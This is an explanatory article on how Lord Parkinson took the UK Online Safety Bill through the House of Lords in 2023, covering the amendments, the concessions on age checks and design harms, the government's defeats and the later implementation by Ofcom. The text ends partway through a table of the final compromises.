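# Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay and the Online Safety Bill in the House of Lords

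## The Bill, the minister and the Lords procedure

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the United Kingdom's main law on illegal and harmful online material. It places duties on social media platforms, forums, dating apps, search engines and pornography sites, and makes Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for enforcing them. The Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) puts full implementation at mid-2027.

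Stephen Parkinson, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, was the Conservative minister who took the Bill through the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, from February to September 2023. Peers won concessions from the government in three ways. Parkinson tabled government amendments, which are changes proposed in a minister's name that normally pass without a vote. On a few points the House outvoted him, and the government then had to reach an agreement with peers. Elsewhere he left the text unchanged but gave an assurance in debate, which is a statement on the record of what the Bill meant or what the government would do.

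### Where the Bill came from

Ministers published a strategy paper on internet safety in 2017, a white paper (a formal statement of policy) in 2019 and a draft Bill in May 2021. The Bill more than doubled in length, to around 300 pages (Bernard, 2023, *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages*). A joint committee of MPs and peers took evidence on the draft and reported in December 2021. Several of its members later led the scrutiny in the Lords, and Parkinson advised less experienced colleagues to consult them before tabling amendments because they knew the Bill well.

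The government introduced the Bill in March 2022, and it spent ten months in the Commons. *It's (nearly) here* (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2023) counts eight Secretaries of State between the first policy commitments and the final vote. The largest change came late in 2022, when ministers removed the duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults and MPs sent part of the Bill back to committee. Orla MacRae, an official responsible for the legislation, said in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that ministers removed the duties because companies might delete lawful speech to be safe if the government drew up categories of harmful but lawful content. In a Lords speech that Parallel Parliament reprints, a former member of the joint committee regretted this "last-minute radical surgery" and how far the Bill had moved from the white paper's single overarching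 duty of care.

MPs finished with the Bill on 17 January 2023 and it reached the Lords the next day.

### What the Bill required

Parkinson explained how the Bill would work when he opened the first Lords debate, which Parallel Parliament's *Second Reading* (2023) reproduces from the official record. The duties on illegal content applied to all search engines and user-to-user services in scope. User-to-user services are online services where users can encounter content that other users post, upload or generate. Each provider had to assess the risk of illegal content or activity on its service and put proportionate systems in place against it. For priority offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, revenge pornography and encouraging suicide, companies had to take steps to stop people from encountering the material at all. For other illegal content, they needed systems to remove it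 swiftly once someone had flagged it.

Providers of services that children were likely to use had further duties. They had to assess the risks to children, including risks from functionalities, meaning features such as livestreaming and private messaging that affect what users can do or encounter. They then had to protect children from two tiers of content that adults may lawfully see. The first tier was primary priority content, such as pornography and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, which providers had to prevent children from encountering. The second was priority content, such as bullying and abuse, from which they had to protect children in the age groups at risk. These duties depended on telling children from adults, so the Bill referred to age assurance, meaning age verification or age estimation. In February 2023 it did not mandate a particular method, and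 it left the categories of harmful content to later regulations.

Ministers offered adults a "triple shield". One part was the duties on illegal content, and the other two applied only to Category 1 services. These are user-to-user services that meet thresholds set in regulations and so carry the heaviest duties. In practice, Parkinson meant platforms such as those of Meta, Twitter and TikTok. Category 1 services had to write clear terms of service and enforce them, and could not take down lawful posts that their terms allowed. They also had to give adults tools to reduce their exposure to certain content, such as material encouraging self-harm, and to filter out unverified users.

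Ofcom was to write codes of practice setting out measures that services could take to comply, and to act against companies that failed to comply. It could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its annual qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. If fines failed or did not match the severity of the breach, it could ask a court to block access to a site or cut off its income from payments and advertising.

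### An arts minister with another department's Bill

Parkinson had long been close to the policy. His official UK government biography, *Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay*, lists him as a special adviser at the Home Office from 2012 to 2015 and as Theresa May's political secretary in Downing Street from 2016 to 2019. In his closing speech on the Bill (Parallel Parliament, 2023), he recalled that he was at the Home Office when the work "was first mooted". He added that people had thought it crazy to regulate the internet when the idea appeared in the Conservatives' 2017 manifesto, but that the main complaint now was that the government had not done it sooner.

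Lord Parkinson joined the Lords in October 2019, served as a government whip, and became a junior minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in September 2021. He was out of office for under six weeks in the autumn of 2022. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay* records that he sat on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee for five days during that gap. He appeared before the same committee as a witness three months later.

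On 7 February 2023, six days after Parkinson opened the Lords debate, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, split the department. The UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023) made passing the rest of the Bill a priority for a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State responsible for the Bill, and Paul Scully, the technology minister, both moved there (UK government, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2023). Parkinson stayed at a smaller culture department. His portfolio covered libraries, museums, heritage and cultural diplomacy, and did not mention online safety (UK government, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State for Arts and Heritage*). The new department had its own Lords minister, Viscount Camrose, but Parkinson kept responsibility for the Bill. In April he wrote to all peers as Minister for Arts & Heritage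 to answer points from the second day of committee (Parkinson, *Online Safety Bill*, 2023).

The minister who faced the Lords did not work for the Secretary of State whose policy he was defending, so any substantial concession meant persuading colleagues in another department. At the end, Lord Knight, on the Labour front bench, praised Parkinson's "masterclass of managing upwards". The praise was fairly specific for an occasion when compliments are customary, and Knight's colleague Lord Stevenson repeated it. Stevenson added that Parkinson had steered the Bill "largely single-handedly" and had turned down Labour's proposals very politely and "absolutely firmly".

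### How a Bill moves through the Lords

The official notes to the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) list the dates of the Bill's stages in the Lords. Second reading, a general debate on the whole Bill, took place on 1 February. Committee stage, where peers go through the text line by line, took ten days between 19 April and 22 June. Report stage, the usual point for decisive votes, was held on 6, 10, 12, 17 and 19 July. Third reading, for tidying up, followed on 6 September. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 12 September, and peers accepted the Commons' response without a vote on 19 September.

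Those notes label the committee stage "Grand Committee", but the House of Lords' *Sixth Marshalled List of Amendments* has the heading "Committee of the Whole House". The whole House can hold a division (a recorded vote) and a Grand Committee cannot, so peers could have forced votes from April onwards. They rarely do so in committee. Peers usually table amendments at that stage to make the minister explain the text or show what he might accept. They then withdraw them and can return at report stage with versions that meet his objections. A peer who forces a vote early and loses shows the minister that he has enough votes to defeat the amendment, and even a peer who wins has skipped the private talks in which government lawyers might have drafted something workable. According to Today's Family Lawyer's *House of Commons*, this Bill's committee stage ended with government amendments in the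 text and no opposition ones.

Little can be changed at third reading, and a peer who wants to reopen a subject then generally needs the minister to have agreed to this at report stage. Knight said he had "to press quite hard" for Parkinson to leave open the possibility of returning to one of Ofcom's powers.

The government negotiated with peers because it could lose votes in the Lords. In 2023 the Conservatives were the largest party there but held well short of half the seats, so Labour, the Liberal Democrats and enough independent crossbenchers could defeat the government, more easily when some Conservatives joined them. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill completes passage through parliament* (2023) lists four divisions at report stage, of which the government lost three. The government could use its Commons majority to reverse such defeats, but both Houses must agree the same text before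 a Bill can become law. A reversal therefore sends the Bill back to the Lords, and the exchange ("ping-pong") continues until one side gives way or offers an amendment in lieu, a replacement for the change it rejects.

Ping-pong takes time, and this Bill had little to spare. As Rowe (2022) explained in *The return of the UK's Online Safety Bill*, it could not carry over into another parliamentary session. It would fall if it had not passed when the current session ended in the autumn of 2023. The deadline also put pressure on the peers demanding changes, because most of them had campaigned for regulation for years and did not want the Bill to fail.

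### The peers across the table

Twelve peers matter most to what followed. Their interests cut across party lines, and five of them sat on Parkinson's own benches.

| Peer | Benches | Part in the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Baroness Kidron | Crossbench | Chair of the 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights charity; led on child safety |
| Baroness Harding of Winscombe | Conservative | Former chief executive of TalkTalk; long-standing campaigner on children's internet safety |
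| Lord Bethell | Conservative | Pressed for age verification on pornography and for researchers' access to data |
| Baroness Morgan of Cotes | Conservative | Former culture secretary; wanted a code on violence against women and girls |
| Baroness Stowell of Beeston | Conservative | Chair of the Communications and Digital Committee; sought limits on ministers' power over Ofcom |
| Lord Stevenson of Balmacara | Labour | Front-bencher and joint committee member; proposed an ombudsman |
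| Lord Knight of Weymouth | Labour | Front-bencher and joint committee member |
| Baroness Merron | Labour | Front-bencher; opened for Labour at second reading |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | Led for the party; joint committee member |
| Lord Allan of Hallam | Liberal Democrat | Questioned how Ofcom's technical powers would work |
| Lord Moylan | Conservative | Sceptic who raised free speech and the position of Wikipedia |
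| Baroness Fox of Buckley | Non-affiliated | Free speech critic, wary of the breadth of Ofcom's powers |

Moylan and Fox were in a small minority, and most of the pressure on Parkinson came from peers who wanted the Bill to do more. At second reading, Moylan compared the mood of the House to a conference of medieval clerics (Parallel Parliament, *All 17 Lord Moylan contributions to the Online Safety Act 2023*).

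### His opening position

On 25 January, a week before second reading, Parkinson, Scully and MacRae gave evidence to Stowell's committee. Scully and MacRae did most of the talking, and much of the session concerned clause 39. Ofcom would draft a code, consult on it and submit it to the Secretary of State, who could direct Ofcom to change it for reasons of "public policy". The government was offering to limit this power to exceptional circumstances and to replace "public policy" with a list of reasons, which Computer Weekly gives as national security, public safety, public health, international relations and obligations, economic policy, and burden to business.

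Stowell objected that comparable powers usually apply in emergencies or on grounds of national security. Harding accepted that ministers might know more than Ofcom about security threats, but could not see why they needed a power over burdens on business. Lord Lipsey, a Labour peer co-ordinating backbench amendments, imagined a Secretary of State blocking a code after meeting a friend in a corridor. Scully conceded that a minister could in theory send a code back more than once before Parliament saw it. Lipsey told the ministers that the Lords would not accept the clause: "It is not a runner." The ministers replied that Ofcom would already have consulted in public, that the reasons for a direction would go to Parliament, and that Parliament would have the final say on the code. Those safeguards partly answer the fear of a secret deal, but they do not explain why economic policy was on the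 list.

Parkinson was conciliatory but largely noncommittal. He was "open-minded" about a joint committee of both Houses to oversee digital regulation, but pointed out that a statute cannot oblige Parliament to create one. He sided with Scully, who opposed having the protective tools for adults on by default because he thought it would interfere with free expression.

At second reading, Parkinson listed amendments that the government would table. One would make senior managers criminally liable if they had consented to or connived in ignoring enforceable requirements, risking serious harm to children. This followed pressure in the Commons, where MPs had debated a new clause carrying jail sentences of up to two years, according to SCL's *Online Safety Bill passes third reading in House of Commons* (2023). Category 1 services would have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Ofcom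 would have to consult the Children's Commissioner for England, the Victims' Commissioner and the domestic abuse commissioner on its codes. Parkinson also confirmed the two changes to clause 39, and promised to remove the Bill's protections for publishers from news outlets under sanctions, such as RT. Ministers had already promised much of this to MPs, so the list is a poor measure of what peers themselves won.

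Parkinson was "presently unconvinced" by Stevenson's proposal for an online safety ombudsman, to whom users could take complaints that a platform had failed to resolve. He argued that ombudsmen in other sectors were expensive and often underused, and dealt mainly with complaints that end in financial compensation, which few complaints about online content would. Ofcom, he said, could instead make a company fix its complaints system. This deals with platforms that handle complaints badly in general, but it leaves individual users with nowhere to take a particular grievance. Parkinson also declined to restore risk assessments for adults. He resisted basing the new offence of cyberflashing (sending unsolicited sexual images) on consent because the Law Commission had warned of criminalising young people over misjudged jokes.

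He was more conciliatory on other proposals. He noted how many peers supported Bethell's proposals for pornography sites and looked forward to more discussion. On bereaved parents' access to their children's data, for which Kidron had campaigned, he promised further work with the Ministry of Justice. Kidron had warned him that she considered her amendments necessary to close gaps in the Bill, not merely probing. Merron asked to see the government's changes early, complaining that ministers habitually produced major ones only at report stage.

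Stevenson, winding up for Labour, proposed that the two sides identify what they could agree on, keep votes to a minimum and, if possible, have a finished Bill by report stage. He said he could think of no issue that Labour would push to ping-pong. This gave up some of the opposition's leverage on the first evening, though it did not bind the crossbenchers or the Conservative rebels. Parkinson accepted the offer in general terms and promised to write to peers and hold a series of meetings on particular themes before committee stage.

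## Changes the government agreed to write into the Bill

Peers won most of their changes through the letters and meetings that Parkinson promised at second reading. After a peer tabled an amendment in committee, Parkinson would set out the government's position, often without committing himself, and answer remaining points in a letter to all peers. Officials and government lawyers then met the peer in private. If ministers agreed to a change, Parkinson tabled it at report stage in the government's own wording, and the peer who had asked for it often co-signed. The House of Lords' *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2023) lists Baroness Kidron as a co-signatory of the main amendments about age checks, Baroness Merron of those on tools for adult users, and Lord Stevenson of those on deadlines for Ofcom. The second signature showed other peers that the campaigner was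 content, so they had little reason to force a vote.

The government accepted a peer's wording for Amendment 40, on filtering out unverified users, and Parkinson added his name to it. Stephen Kinsella of the campaign group Clean Up the Internet pointed out during the Bill's passage that ministers rarely accept a peer's own wording in committee.

The largest batch of concessions came on 29 June, a week after committee stage ended. Parkinson wrote to all peers that day to answer questions from the last three days of committee, and some of his answers announced concessions. He referred peers to a separate letter about his amendments for report stage. Stevenson had asked what Ofcom could learn about the "scope" of a platform's terms of service, and Parkinson replied that Ofcom would now be able to demand information about their scope and how the company had developed them. Lord Knight got no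 change on Ofcom's own transparency reports, which it would publish but not have to lay before Parliament.

The day after Parkinson tabled the package, the government published a summary with a list of nine further sets of amendments to come. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) write in *Strengthening the user empowerment tools in The Online Safety Bill* that many of the changes responded to cross-party pressure in committee. But the new offences of sharing intimate images without consent, for example, fulfilled commitments that ministers had made in the Commons.

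### Age checks for pornography and other material

When the Bill reached the Lords, clause 11 required user-to-user services to keep primary priority content from children, "for example, by using age verification". Clause 72 required sites that publish their own pornography to ensure that children could not normally encounter it, but did not oblige them to check ages.

Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, argued in committee that both kinds of site should meet the same standard. In the debate on 23 May, the Bishop of Oxford asked Parkinson to explain what the government intended to do. The government did so in its June package. Amendment 38 required a user-to-user service that identifies primary priority content on its site to use age verification or age estimation to keep children from that content. The method had to be "highly effective" at correctly determining whether a user is a child. Amendment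 210 put the same test into clause 72. Other amendments ruled out self-declaration, where users state their own age, and required Ofcom to consider whether a method was easy to use and worked for everyone.

Amendment 38 exempts services from the age-check requirement if their terms ban the material for all users. Kidron asked whether a company would have to enforce its ban to qualify. Parkinson said in the 10 July debate (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2023) that he expected these companies to protect children through effective moderation and user reporting. They would still have a duty to keep children from the material. Not requiring age checks for banned content makes sense, but the exception gives a platform that enforces its ban poorly an argument against checking ages.

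Lord Bethell called the package a "huge victory". Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat who had campaigned on the subject for a decade, could not speak because she had missed the opening of the debate late on the previous Thursday, so Lord Clement-Jones passed on her view that the package was a landmark.

Lord Allan was more cautious, pointing out that adults would have to pass the same checks and that nobody had yet built a system that would let them prove their age easily without giving personal data to every site. He suggested digital certificates, held on a user's device, that would confirm only that the user was over 18. In response to Allan's earlier concerns, Parkinson had already tabled an amendment requiring Ofcom to report on how well age checks worked, what they cost and how they affected privacy. Allan welcomed the amendment as a way to avoid "another cookie banner".

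Kidron wanted two more principles in the text: that companies should use age-check data only to check age, and that they should either store it securely or discard it. Parkinson refused, arguing that the Bill and data protection law already protected privacy and that courts would assume the extra words meant something different. Clement-Jones asked for exact references in writing, which Parkinson supplied in a letter on 19 July. The risk of conflicting legal duties was a fair objection to Kidron's wording, but it did not answer her wider argument that an explicit privacy commitment would help the public trust the checks.

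### The lists of content harmful to children

At second reading, Parkinson said later regulations on harmful content would make companies' obligations clear, according to Parallel Parliament. At report stage, he removed the power to make those regulations and listed the primary priority and priority content in the Bill instead.

The first list covers only pornography, suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and excludes pornography that consists only of text. The second list includes bullying, abuse, incitement to hatred, graphic depictions of serious injury, dangerous stunts and encouragement to take harmful substances. Companies could now see what they had to address without waiting for further legislation, and Ofcom could start on its codes sooner.

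Writing the lists into the Bill also made their omissions more important. Kidron proposed adding misinformation and sexualised material that falls short of pornography. In her note on the amendment, she said the government had agreed during committee to include misinformation, but the government's list contained neither. Ministers kept a power to add to the lists. According to a UK Parliament amendment paper, they could add content to the priority list only if it presented a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. They could not add content to either list if the risk came from its potential financial impact.

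Lord Moylan and Baroness Fox objected that the listed categories could catch legitimate speech. Some of the wording is broad. Content aimed at a person may count as bullying if it is "humiliating or degrading", which could describe some satire. Fox had separately warned that the Bill might become a major threat to adults' free expression. The two peers proposed that Ofcom have "special regard" to freedom of expression when writing its codes.

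In a letter of 29 June, Parkinson answered Moylan's related complaint that a new offence of sending false communications would lead platforms to remove too much. He replied that Ofcom would judge a company's systems as a whole and would not penalise individual moderation decisions. Platforms also had to have particular regard to freedom of expression, and could train moderators to understand context. The same points apply to the children's lists and reduce the pressure on companies to restrict every doubtful post, but a cautious company may still find it safer to hide something harmless than to show a child something on the list.

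There is some evidence that companies have done this. Irandoost and Parry's *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation* describes cases that BBC Verify found after the children's duties took effect in July 2025. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies or graphic images. It also restricted a speech in Parliament about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's site. X lifted the warning on the Gaza video after BBC Verify contacted the company. The cases support Moylan and Fox's concern, but they do not show how common such restrictions are, or whether the statutory wording or X's systems caused them.

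### Information about a child who has died

Kidron had attended the inquest of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after viewing large amounts of self-harm material. She told peers that a Meta representative had said at the inquest that images of blood running down a young woman's legs did not break the company's rules. Kidron and bereaved families wanted parents and coroners to be able to find out what a child had seen.

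The Bill originally did not require companies to deal with bereaved parents' requests. At second reading Parkinson promised only further work with the Ministry of Justice, but at report stage he tabled a new chapter, co-signed by Kidron, Knight and Clement-Jones. It requires companies to explain in their terms how parents can request information about a dead child's use of the service, what evidence parents need to provide and what kinds of information they can expect. Companies must also offer a helpline or similar route, respond in a timely manner and run a complaints procedure. For coroners, the government proposed that Ofcom could write expert reports, require companies to provide information about a child's social media use and share that information without the companies' consent.

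Coroners gained more than parents did. A coroner can ask Ofcom to use its legal powers. Parents have a right to a clear process and a prompt answer, but what a company discloses still depends largely on its own policy. The duties to parents also apply only if the child used a service in one of Ofcom's three regulated categories. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later allowed Ofcom to order companies to preserve a dead child's data for an investigation. It remains unclear how far the 2023 provisions have helped families.

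### Smaller concessions

On several other subjects, Parkinson offered weaker measures than peers had asked for. Baroness Morgan wanted a code on violence against women and girls. Parkinson agreed instead to require Ofcom to publish guidance, and she co-signed the amendment. Ofcom must consult the victims' and domestic abuse commissioners on the guidance, but companies do not have to follow it. Kinsella still counted it among the main improvements at report stage.

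Parkinson had opposed switching on protective tools for adults by default. As a compromise, Category 1 services would have to ask all registered adults, at the earliest opportunity, whether they want the tools on or off. He had also rejected Stevenson's proposed ombudsman. The government now proposed that Ofcom review how well platforms handled complaints, after which ministers could require Category 1 services to offer independent dispute resolution.

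Baroness Harding campaigned for action on app stores, but in its June summary the government promised only that Ofcom would research their role in children's access to harmful content. By the second day of report stage, Parkinson had also tabled a power for ministers to regulate app stores if, once Ofcom had reported, they found a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. This would allow a later government to act without a new Act of Parliament, but would not require it to do so.

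The package also extended senior managers' criminal liability to failures to tackle child sexual abuse material. A new introductory clause set out the Bill's purpose, and the Bishop of Oxford welcomed it for making safety by design the legislation's aim. There was a separate dispute over whether the Bill's duties covered harm from design as well as from content, and peers took it to a vote.

Baroness Stowell won substantial limits on ministers' power to direct Ofcom to change its codes. Parkinson's amendments removed economic policy and burdens on business as permitted reasons. Ministers could still intervene to meet international obligations, or for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations. According to Parallel Parliament, he adopted two of Stowell's proposals on disclosure at third reading. Ministers must lay a direction before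 Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. If publishing it would damage security or foreign relations, they must instead tell Parliament that they have issued a direction, which kind of code it concerns and why they are withholding it.

The government also narrowed Ofcom's power to inspect algorithms. It wanted Ofcom to observe tests in which a company runs a set of data through its system and records the output. Knight, Allan, Moylan and Fox thought the proposed power of "remote access" was too wide. After talks with technology companies over the summer, Parkinson limited it to viewing specified information remotely. Only a person authorised by Ofcom could use it, and the company would get at least seven days' notice.

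Baroness Kennedy wanted the offence of sending threatening communications to cover threats that someone other than the sender would carry out. Parkinson said it already did, but at third reading he amended the clause to make this explicit.

Knight made his remark about "managing upwards" in the same debate, and also credited Parkinson with "reasonable resolutions to previously intractable issues". During the debate, Parkinson apologised for not having seen a report on the Bill that the Lords committee on delegated powers had published six days earlier, and promised a reply before the committee met the next morning. The peers' tributes are good evidence of how he worked with the House, but not of whether the changes would protect children.

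### Effects by late 2026

Ritchie had asked for the duties on sites that publish pornography to start at the same time as those on sites where users post it. Parkinson confirmed that they would, but they began about six months apart. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) opened in January 2025 and concentrated first on publishers. User-to-user services' duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025, 21 months after Royal Assent. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that it was investigating whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, had complied with its duty to keep children from pornography.

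Ofcom published the first official evidence on results the following month, in its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026). One of Parkinson's amendments determined its timing. Ofcom originally had three years from the first regulations on harmful content to produce the report. Once the lists were in the Bill, the three years ran from the passing of the Act.

Ofcom found that the new measures had so far not "significantly" changed the amount of harm to children from social media (William, 2026, *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*). At a hearing on 3 November, the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee said Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure nine months after the duties came into force.

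Nine months is a short time to judge the law. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, told the committee that a flat figure might mean regulation was only keeping pace with new harms. Lorna Woods, whose work with William Perrin helped shape the Bill's duty-of-care approach, said enforcement was only beginning. Both helped develop the policy and have reason to defend it, but they are right that the figure cannot show what would have happened without the Act. Smith (2026) adds in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that a law requiring Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years to implement.

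In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Woods also said that she had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions, but that its codes concentrated on things the Act specifically mentioned, such as systems for taking down content and highly effective age verification. If she is right, Kidron and Bethell were wise to insist on statutory wording for age checks. In a less encouraging example, Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft Bill, said that the Act plainly requires platforms to prevent access to illegal content, but that Ofcom denies they have a duty to look for it proactively.

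Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, told an inquiry in September 2026 that children believed the Act had made "no difference" to their lives online (Howse, 2026, *UK's Ofcom faces info demand; Children's Commissioner criticizes impact of OSA*). She thought that implementation had focused too much on harmful content and too little on the risks from platform design.

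## Votes the government lost and the compromises that followed

The government lost votes on three subjects on which ministers and peers had not agreed beforehand. On 10 July 2023 peers passed Amendment 35, on harm to children from a service's design, by 240 votes to 168. On 12 July they passed Amendment 180, on animal torture content, by 211 to 171. On 19 July, the last day of report stage, they passed Amendment 245, on which services count as Category 1, by 196 to 183.

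### Whether a feature can harm a child

Under Baroness Kidron's Amendment 35, user-to-user services also had to assess the risk from "features, functionalities or behaviours" harmful to children, including any that a service's design or operation created. Companion amendments required companies to reduce that harm and to protect children in the age groups at risk. Lord Stevenson, Baroness Harding and the Bishop of Oxford co-signed the main amendments.

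Kidron argued that children can come to harm online without seeing harmful content. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2023), she described the small rewards that keep a child scrolling or playing a game, and systems that push 13-year-old boys towards Andrew Tate, an influencer known for misogyny, only because another boy of that age has watched him. She wanted companies to make their features suitable for children's ages, but did not ask for any feature to be banned, since a location feature, for example, is useful on a map but dangerous if it shows a predator where a child is.

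Harding told peers that she had been tracking her teenage daughter's phone during a school trip to America, and shivered each time at how easily a predator could do the same. She said that the Bill now spelled out every other kind of harm, and that leaving this one out risked confusion later. She accepted that the amendments might be badly drafted and offered to support a government version instead.

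Some of the supporting evidence was weaker than the speeches suggested. The Tate example depends on content, because the boys would come to little harm if his videos were about an innocuous subject. Lord Clement-Jones quoted the joint committee's report on the draft Bill in Kidron's support, but the passage stated that design risks "only materialise when the content concerned is harmful", which is close to the government's position. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, gave a better example, "Milly", a girl who accepts a search suggestion about weight loss. The platform then shows her thinner and thinner women, although none of the videos she first watches meets the Bill's definition of primary priority content.

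Parkinson agreed that a platform's design was often the biggest single factor in whether a child suffered harm, but said the Bill already dealt with this. Clause 11(5) applied the child safety duties to how a service was designed, operated and used, as well as to its content, and the new introductory clause made safety by design an aim of the legislation. A company with a messaging function would have to consider how that function increased the risk of bullying and act on its findings. He had also tabled amendments recognising that harm can build up when a child sees content repeatedly or when several functionalities work together.

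Several peers asked why, if the Bill already covered design, the government objected to saying so. Parkinson replied that new wording could create legal uncertainty, which companies might exploit to evade their duties. LBC reported his warning that the changes could "weaken" the Bill.

Parkinson explained the problem more fully on 19 July, when peers debated further amendments on the subject. According to Parallel Parliament, one amendment would have defined "functionality" to include any system or process that affects users. Parkinson said companies would then have to assess harmless features, such as one that adjusts a page to the user's device and language, and would pay less attention to dangerous ones. He also said that repeating terms used elsewhere in the Bill could lead courts to read the existing references more narrowly. These were reasonable objections to a very broad definition,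 but they had less force against Amendment 35, which applied only to features harmful to children.

Before the vote on 10 July, Parkinson offered to continue talks and return to the subject at third reading. He warned that if Kidron forced a vote, the House would have settled the matter and could not reopen it then. Stevenson thought a vote unnecessary when the two sides were so close, but Labour had instructed its peers to support Kidron if she called one. Kidron told the House that in private talks the government had treated harm separate from content as a red line. She pressed the amendment to a vote and won by 72. The three bishops who voted all supported her, according to Church in Parliament (2023), a website that records bishops' votes and speeches.

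The argument resumed on 19 July, when Parkinson told peers that "a design choice does not in isolation harm a user". He said an algorithm causes harm by pushing harmful content to someone, or by pushing content repeatedly and in volume. Harding interrupted to ask whether he accepted that there could be harm without content. His reasoning so far had implied that there could not, because it treated features as harmful only through what they deliver to users.

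Suppose an app suggests a 12-year-old girl's profile to an adult stranger and lets him message her. On Parkinson's account, the suggestion and the message button do not harm her until the man writes. His messages are content, and if they are sexual, he is committing a crime and the company's duties on illegal content apply. Those duties offer substantial protection against a common offence. Paul Scully, Parkinson's counterpart in the Commons, told MPs that police had recorded 6,350 offences related to sexual communication with a child in the previous year.

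But the man may begin with friendly messages about school or games, which are neither illegal nor on the Bill's lists of harmful content. A company that only looks for harmful messages may find nothing until he has gained the girl's trust. If it asks instead whether strangers should be able to find and contact children, it can turn off the suggestion before he writes to her. Parkinson could reply that the risk assessment already required companies to consider messaging functions, but Kidron's wording made it harder for companies to treat the question as secondary.

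Parkinson was right that an unused message button harms nobody, but the law does not therefore have to define the danger by what people send. Compulsive use is a harder case for him, because a child who loses sleep when an app keeps playing cartoons has not seen anything on the lists. Parkinson said the general duty to reduce risks covered content that became harmful because of how an algorithm delivered it. He rejected Russell's proposal to extend the stricter protection duties to such content, because companies would then have to protect children from "inherently harmless content". This is a sensible limit on those duties, but his reason for it also supports Kidron's view that some of the harm comes from the feature.

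### Animal torture

Baroness Merron's Amendment 180 required the Secretary of State to review offences under the Communications Act 2003 and the Animal Welfare Act 2006 within six months of the Bill becoming law. The review would determine whether those offences covered encouraging or assisting animal torture online, or sharing content related to it. If they did, ministers would have to add them to the Bill's priority offences.

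Labour had raised the subject in the Commons more than a year earlier. Its spokesperson, Alex Davies-Jones, cited RSPCA figures showing that reports of animal abuse on social media rose from 157 in 2019 to 756 in 2021. The figures show that the problem went beyond a few notorious videos, but they do not show on their own how much abuse increased, because reports can also rise when more people know where to complain.

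### One word in the Category 1 rules

The Bill required the conditions for Category 1 to cover both a service's number of users and its functionality. Baroness Morgan's Amendment 245 changed "and" to "or" so that the heaviest duties could apply to small sites whose content and design made them dangerous.

Morgan's examples appear in Parallel Parliament's *213 Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay debates involving the Department for Digital*. The man who killed worshippers at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 had used Gab, a small far-right network. Jake Davison, who killed five people in Plymouth in 2021, had used small forums for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Morgan also read from an email by the sister of Zoe Lyalle, an autistic 18-year-old who killed herself in 2020 after someone had pointed her towards a method on an online forum. The forum was still emailing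 Lyalle's account after her death.

An invented forum illustrates the effect of the change. It has 20,000 British users, recommends posts to them and lets them message strangers, and many of its members encourage one another's eating disorders. If ministers set two conditions for Category 1, five million users and a system that recommends posts, the forum meets only the second, so it stays outside the category under the "and" rule. It must still deal with illegal content and, if children are likely to use it, protect them. But it does not have to give its adult users tools to avoid posts that encourage eating disorders or to filter out unverified accounts.

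The "or" rule would allow ministers to set a Category 1 condition based on functionality alone. If they did, the forum would qualify, but so would a village noticeboard that recommended posts. Ministers would need to choose a narrower functionality or add another condition to separate the two. Morgan and Lord Knight spoke of giving Ofcom more flexibility, but the Secretary of State would set the conditions and Ofcom would decide which services met them.

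Parkinson therefore objected that a future minister might set a condition on functionality alone and catch many harmless local forums, or one on size alone and catch large public-interest sites with few features. He also said that Ofcom feared more legal challenges to its decisions. He added that the cases Morgan had described involved illegal activity, and that being small did not exempt a service from the duties on illegal content. This was only a partial answer, because the Category 1 tools for adults also covered some legal material. Morgan replied that every Bill creates some legal uncertainty. She won by 13 votes, the smallest majority of the three.

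Lord Moylan was worried about Wikipedia, which is very widely read but relies on volunteers to write and edit it. Parkinson seemed to have Wikipedia in mind when he spoke of large sites with limited features. At third reading on 6 September, Moylan raised Wikipedia again and said he was concerned that Parliament would have too little say over which services were in Category 1. Parkinson answered that the Secretary of State, who was accountable to Parliament, would set the thresholds and Ofcom would only apply them. He had already agreed that both Houses must approve the first Category 1 regulations, which gave Parliament a say in the general rule but not in whether it applied to Wikipedia.

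### The September settlement

By third reading, Parkinson was holding talks with peers about design and Category 1. Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative MP, helped find wording both sides could accept. When the Bill returned to the Commons on 12 September, Scully told MPs that Kidron's amendments treated design as a source of harm in itself, which did not fit the Bill's framework and risked legal confusion and delay. MPs replaced some of the Lords' amendments and adjusted or rejected others. The following week, Parkinson put motions to peers that set out the changes.

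| Subject | What the Lords had passed | What both Houses agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Children's risk assessments | Assess features that are harmful to children | Assess how design affects the risk of harm, including functions that let adults find or contact children and features, such as autoplay, that affect how much children use the service |
| Duties to protect children | Reduce harm from features and protect children in age groups at risk | No new duty |
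| Search engines | Reduce harm from search functions that expose children to harmful features | Assess how design affects the risk, including suggested searches |
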